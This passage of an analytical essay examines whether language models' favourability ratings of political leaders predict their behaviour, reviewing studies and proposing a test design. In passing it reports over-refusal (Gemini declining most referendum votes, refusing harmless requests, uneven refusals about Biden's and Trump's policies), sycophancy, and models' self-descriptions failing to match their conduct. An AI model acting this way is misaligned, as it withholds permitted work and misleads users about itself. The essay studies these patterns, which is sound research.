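score = a + b × favour

Here a is how high scores generally run in a language, and b is how strongly differences in favour affect the score. If two languages differ only in a, every leader's score shifts by the same amount (a level shift), and the gaps between leaders are still comparable. If b differs, the gap can shrink even though the model's relative favour has not changed. In the agreement formula above, b is 1 − c.

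Invented leaders can help estimate *a*. No text about them exists in any language, so a difference between their English and Mandarin scores must come from something other than their reputation. Chang and colleagues used invented names only as a recognition check. A FavScore version would also need invented countries, because many of the questions mention the country. It should use names from several regions, since Elbouanani and colleagues found that models gave invented Russian and other non-Western names lower labels.

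Invented leaders probably all score near the same point, so they are little help in estimating b, the factor by which a language stretches or compresses the scale. To estimate it, researchers could add people with no political role and much the same reputation everywhere, such as admired scientists and notorious murderers. Suppose the murderers average −0.40 and the scientists +0.40 in English, but −0.10 and +0.38 in Mandarin. The gap between them shrinks from 0.80 to 0.48, so b in Mandarin is 0.6 times its English value. A gap of 0.18 between two groups of leaders should then shrink to about 0.11 even if relative favour stays the same, so only a drop below that would need a political explanation.

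Back-translation would test whether the translated wording contributes to the difference in scores. A translator who has not seen the original translates the Mandarin questionnaire back into English, and the model answers both English versions. If the new version produces scores closer to the Mandarin ones than the original does, the translation explains at least part of the difference. The table lists further tests and what each explanation predicts.

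| Explanation | Reading it fits | Invented leaders in Mandarin | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different training text | Repeats the training text | Little change | Scores follow the tone of each language's text about the leader |
| Answer words differ in strength | Produced by the questionnaire | Scores shift | A new translation of the labels changes the result |
| Greater tendency to agree | Produced by the questionnaire | Scores rise | The model also agrees more often that a leader is dishonest |
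| Different refusal rates | Role or questionnaire | Depends on what the model skips | The difference disappears on questions answered in both languages |
| Language signals the audience | Belongs to the role | Uncertain | An English prompt describing a user in China has a similar effect |

Researchers could run one of these tests on the existing FavScore answers to the questions about anger and fear. If DeepSeek became more favourable to autocrats in Mandarin, it should answer "yes" less often, whereas a greater tendency to agree would make it answer "yes" more often. The ambiguous answer labels complicate the comparison, but the written explanations should usually make the answer clear.

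## Whether a score predicts what the model does

If a model rates two presidents differently because of an attitude towards them, it should also treat them differently when it summarises their speeches, advises a voter or judges a rumour about them. If the questionnaire produced the difference, it should not appear in these other tasks. If the score belongs to a role the model is playing, it should carry over only to tasks the model performs in that role. A match between the scores and the model's behaviour in other tasks would be strong evidence against the questionnaire explanation, but it would not show whether the score reflects a stance or the training text, because we would expect a match in either case.

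A favourability score need not match a model's behaviour perfectly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites human research in which stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47, while correlations for broad personality traits rarely exceed .20. A favourability score is somewhere between the two, because it concerns a specific person but no specific action.

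### Favour assigned by instruction

Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that favours a leader is more likely to agree with false claims about him. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourable to be towards one of six leaders, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then asked the models to rate the leaders, to check that the instruction had worked, and to state how far they agreed with a list of false claims. In the prompt, they called the claims "statements" and avoided the word "misinformation". They collected 500 responses at each setting.

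The claims came mostly from fact-checking websites, with one flattering and one hostile claim per leader. The flattering claim about Vladimir Putin was that he rides bears, and the hostile one was that he had ordered the destruction of all COVID-19 vaccine stockpiles. The flattering claim about Xi Jinping was that Putin had knelt before him in Moscow, and the hostile one was that Xi was under house arrest after a coup.

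Both models agreed more with flattering falsehoods about a leader when the prompt set a higher favourability. Their agreement with hostile falsehoods mostly fell as favourability rose, but GPT-4o's changed much less than its agreement with flattering ones. DeepSeek's hardly changed for Macron and Xi, because it disagreed with the hostile claims about them at every setting. Chang and colleagues attribute such results to guardrails that suppress attacks more than praise. But the hostile claim about Macron is about his wife, so favourability towards him may have been irrelevant. Because the experiment used only one hostile claim per leader, it cannot show whether differences between leaders were due to the leaders or the claims.

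The researchers conclude that favourability audits can indicate which falsehoods a model will accept, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The experiment does not establish this, because the favourability came from the prompt. It estimates the slope b in

agreement = a + b × assigned favourability

A model told to admire Putin may agree that he rides bears because an admirer would. The slope may therefore show that the model is following the instruction, whereas an auditor needs the slope for the model's own rating. A better test would use the differences between models' uninstructed ratings. Without instructions, DeepSeek rated Xi 1.38 points higher than GPT-4o did. If those ratings predict what the models do, DeepSeek should also be more willing than GPT-4o to believe that Putin knelt before Xi when neither model has any instruction about Xi.

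Other experiments have the same limitation. In Lehr and colleagues' study, the business decisions followed a name that the prompt had assigned. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that giving open-weight models a political role changed their performance on sensitive classification tasks, but cautions that this does not prove a simple link between a model's position on a questionnaire and harm in use.

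### Asking in one conversation and testing in another

Chang and colleagues put the favourability setting, the ratings and the false claims in the same prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues show how much this can matter. They asked 11 models what they intended to do in four tasks, then gave them the tasks, sometimes in the same conversation and sometimes in a new one. One task measured sycophancy, here giving in to a majority, and another measured honesty about confidence. The researchers correlated each model's answers with its behaviour across about 54 runs with different settings.

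In a shared conversation, the correlation averaged .40 across the three tasks involving deliberate behaviour, close to the human figure. The fourth task measured implicit bias, and the researchers found the negative correlation they expected. In separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from .47 to −.07, but for honesty it fell only from .67 to .53. With the tasks pooled, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation.

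The models' stated intentions about sycophancy were fairly similar in both set-ups (.59), but their behaviour was not (−.02). Answering the questions apparently changed what the models did next. This could also have happened when Chang and colleagues' models rated a leader just before judging claims about him.

Kocielnik and colleagues also had the models play 30 characters. This made the models' self-descriptions more stable between conversations, but it did not restore the link between those descriptions and behaviour in any model that had lost it. A role can evidently change how a model describes itself without changing the model's behaviour to match.

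Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used separate conversations throughout. He wrote 300 questions about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers, and asked every model each one 30 times. He then collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same habits. The models' self-descriptions were extremely consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only .09. The highest correlation was .40, for verbosity, and even that was statistically uncertain.

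Two other papers report similar results. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (.35 against .24). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, within a single model, higher self-ratings on some traits were associated with less of the corresponding behaviour.

All four studies are about how models describe themselves, whereas a rating of Putin describes someone else. A model that describes its own habits poorly could still draw on the same learned associations when it rates Putin and when it writes about him. The findings are a reason to test whether favourability scores predict what a model does, but they don't show that the scores would fail to predict it.

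### Authoritarian role models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked eight models about role models from 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics. Gemini 2.5 Flash then identified the political figures in the answers and classified them as democratic or authoritarian. Two people reviewed 100 of its classifications and found them generally plausible, and three other models' classifications largely agreed with Gemini's.

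In English, the same models that rated democratic leaders more favourably in FavScore also named authoritarian figures as role models. Of the role models they named, 38% were political figures, and 35.9% of those were authoritarian, or about 14% of the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named Fidel Castro, Gemini named Bashar al-Assad and Qwen named Daniel Ortega.

This is partly because many countries have had few democratic leaders. For countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2% of the political role models named were authoritarian. But the language models could have named a dissident or a scientist instead, so the shortage of democratic leaders doesn't fully explain the result. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that language models often interpret "role model" loosely, as someone of historical importance. They tested this by rewording the question for three models and 20 countries. In one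 version they defined a role model as a positive example, and in another they asked for famous people. The table shows what share of the political figures named were authoritarian.

| Model and language | "Role model" | With a definition | "Inspirational" | "Famous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, English | 33.3% | 18.8% | 47.1% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, Mandarin | 62.5% | 35.3% | 52.6% | 70.0% |
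| Llama 4 Maverick, English | 30.8% | 26.7% | 25.0% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Mandarin | 63.6% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, English | 33.3% | 31.2% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o, Mandarin | 42.9% | 30.8% | 56.2% | 55.0% |

The definition lowered the share of authoritarian figures in five of the six cases, and asking for famous people raised it in all six. This supports the looser reading, most clearly for DeepSeek, but the definition made little difference to GPT-4o in English and slightly raised Llama's share in Mandarin. The samples also seem small, since 18.8% matches 3 authoritarian figures out of 16, and a fourth would raise it to 25%. The 20 countries include the eight that the paper uses to illustrate authoritarian choices, so the sample is not typical of the 222 nationalities.

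The role-model answers don't really contradict the ratings. FavScore covers leaders in office in April 2025, and of the eight authoritarian figures the paper gives as examples, only Ortega was still in power then. A model can also rate autocrats lower than democratic leaders on average and still name some autocrats as role models when asked about Cuba or Uzbekistan, especially when the difference in ratings is as small as it was in FavScore.

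Across the eight models, there is little sign that the scores predict which role models a model names. If they did, models with a larger FavScore gap between democratic and authoritarian leaders should name fewer authoritarian role models. The rank correlation in English is −0.26, which is in the expected direction but far too weak to mean much with so few models. The share of authoritarian role models also lies between 32.6% and 37.0% for seven of the eight, so there is hardly any difference to predict.

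Comparing results across languages also lets each model serve as its own control. If FavScores predict which role models a model names, models whose FavScore gap narrowed more in Mandarin should also show a larger rise in authoritarian role models. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between these changes is 0.02. It rises to 0.54 without Ministral, whose gap probably narrowed because of a tendency to agree, but excluding a model after seeing the results is a weak basis for a conclusion. A more direct test would check whether a model gives higher FavScores to the current leaders it names as role models than to those it does not name.

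### Swiss policy questions and real referendums

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) provides evidence on newer models, though about policies and parties, not individuals. Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire on proposals such as a national minimum wage. It came from Smartvote, which matches Swiss voters with candidates who share their views. He then had nine leading models vote yes or no on 48 federal referendums held between 2021 and 2026, based on summaries from the official voter booklets. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of them in the main test, which left eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2.

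The models generally agreed most with left-wing parties on Smartvote, but most of them agreed more with centre and centre-right parties on the referendums. Their average agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the centrist party Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points lower on the referendums. A model's left–right position on Smartvote did not predict whether it voted more with the left or the right on the referendums (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55).

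Barmettler suggests that models may endorse progressive principles but hesitate to support specific bills that have costs. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A model that always votes no agrees with each party as often as that party recommends a no. Left-wing parties recommended change more often, so such a model will seem to have moved to the right even if it has no view on the proposals.

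The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than the overall shift towards the centre. With eight models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in size to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a link as strong as the one between people's intentions and behaviour. The models' Smartvote positions were also close together. Some of the drop in agreement may be due to reducing the possible answers from four to two, although Barmettler argues that this could not reverse the order of the parties.

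Models may also be reproducing referendum results from their training data. GPT-5.4's simulated votes matched the winning side 97.9% of the time. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the winning side on referendums held after a model's release, but he could check only some models and had few such votes. A simulated vote is still an answer to a researcher's question. If a lean does not carry over from one kind of question to another, it is risky to assume that it carries over to letters, summaries or advice.

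### Conversations with voters

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) used a thermometer to measure how models changed people's opinions. In May and June 2024, 695 registered US voters rated Joe Biden and Donald Trump from 0 to 10, discussed them with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges, and rated them again. Biden's average rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and Trump's from 3.73 to 3.85, a net shift towards Biden of only 0.16 points, or 1.6 degrees on a 100-degree thermometer. Ratings did not change significantly among 240 people who wrote down their political views without talking to a model.

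The conversations differed from ordinary use because the system prompt required every response to include the model's "own subjective thoughts" on the two candidates' policies. The prompt did not tell the models to persuade anyone or to prefer Biden, but it ruled out the neutral summary they might otherwise have given.

Potter and colleagues also had 18 models vote in a simulated election, and 16 of them chose Biden in all 100 attempts. In free text, the models wrote more about the benefits of Biden's policies than of Trump's (170 words against 147), and they refused to describe the harms of Biden's policies more often than those of Trump's (36% against 17%). The votes and the free text therefore both favoured Biden, but because nearly every model voted for him every time, the votes cannot predict which model's free text will favour him most.

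Models that leaned more strongly towards Biden in the conversations did not clearly have a larger effect on voters. Llama's text was the most favourable to Biden and GPT-4's the least. Compared with people who only wrote down their views, those who talked to GPT-4 moved 2.3 percentage points towards Biden and those who talked to Llama moved 1.5, but the difference between the two models was within the margin of error. Some Trump supporters reacted against text they found too partisan. A score that accurately predicts a model's slant might therefore still be a poor predictor of its influence on voters.

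*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) tested ChatGPT in conditions much closer to everyday use. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races let a browser extension send political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. The extension sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

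Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, and both were given with memory turned on. One was given in reply to a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers call the analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

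A model that almost never endorses anyone could still rate one candidate much higher than another when a questionnaire requires a number. The shift towards the user's party fits the role view better than a single stance, which should favour the same candidate whoever is asking. But the Algorithms+Elections Project reports the effect of memory, a comparison that would cancel out any lean present in all the answers. The audit also did not ask ChatGPT to rate the candidates, so it cannot show whether ratings would have predicted the slant.

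### The missing study

None of these studies compares a model's uninstructed scores for many public figures with its ordinary work involving the same people. FavScore has ratings of 197 leaders but no prose about them, and David Rozado's Manhattan Institute study has only prose about its 290 figures.

The missing study of whether scores predict behaviour could start by having each model rate 200 figures using ten versions of a questionnaire, which would produce 2,000 ratings per model. In separate conversations that don't mention ratings, the same model would do five ordinary tasks for each figure, such as summarising a news story, drafting an introduction for a speech or advising someone whether to attend a rally. Four attempts at each task would produce 4,000 texts. The total of 6,000 requests is fewer than FavScore needed per model and language, although paying people to read the texts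 would cost more.

Some tasks should supply the same facts for every figure and change only the name, as Elbouanani and colleagues did with their sentences. Coders should not know the scores or, where possible, whom a text is about. Potter and colleagues replaced the candidates' names with letters after noticing that their refusal detector flagged answers about Trump more readily than those about Biden. Coders should also record what a text emphasises, since the Princeton researchers found differences in slant without substantial differences in tone.

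Language models could code most of the texts, but people should check a good share of them. In one comparison by Contreras, models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with other models' ratings of their behaviour but at only .18 with human ratings. With model ratings alone, the self-descriptions would have looked fairly valid.

The limit that reliability sets on a correlation applies here to both measures:

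highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the coding)

If the two measures have reliabilities of .67 and .50, the maximum expected correlation between them is about .58, so an observed correlation of .30 would be about half of what was possible. With 200 public figures, the standard error would be about .07, small enough to detect a correlation of .20.

A correlation alone would still not show that the score reveals anything about the particular model. If every model rates Nelson Mandela highly and writes warmly about him, one model's ratings will predict another's prose. The analysis should therefore include the other models' scores:

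warmth of the text = a + b × the model's own score + c × the other models' average score

If b is clearly above zero, the model's own score adds information, as the stance reading predicts when a model has a lean of its own. If only c is clearly above zero, the scores predict behaviour but probably reflect what the models have in common, most likely their training text. If both are close to zero even though the scores and the coding are reliable, the result gives the questionnaire view considerable support. To test the role view, researchers could collect ratings and texts under several system prompts and see whether scores predict a model's writing better when it plays the same role in both.
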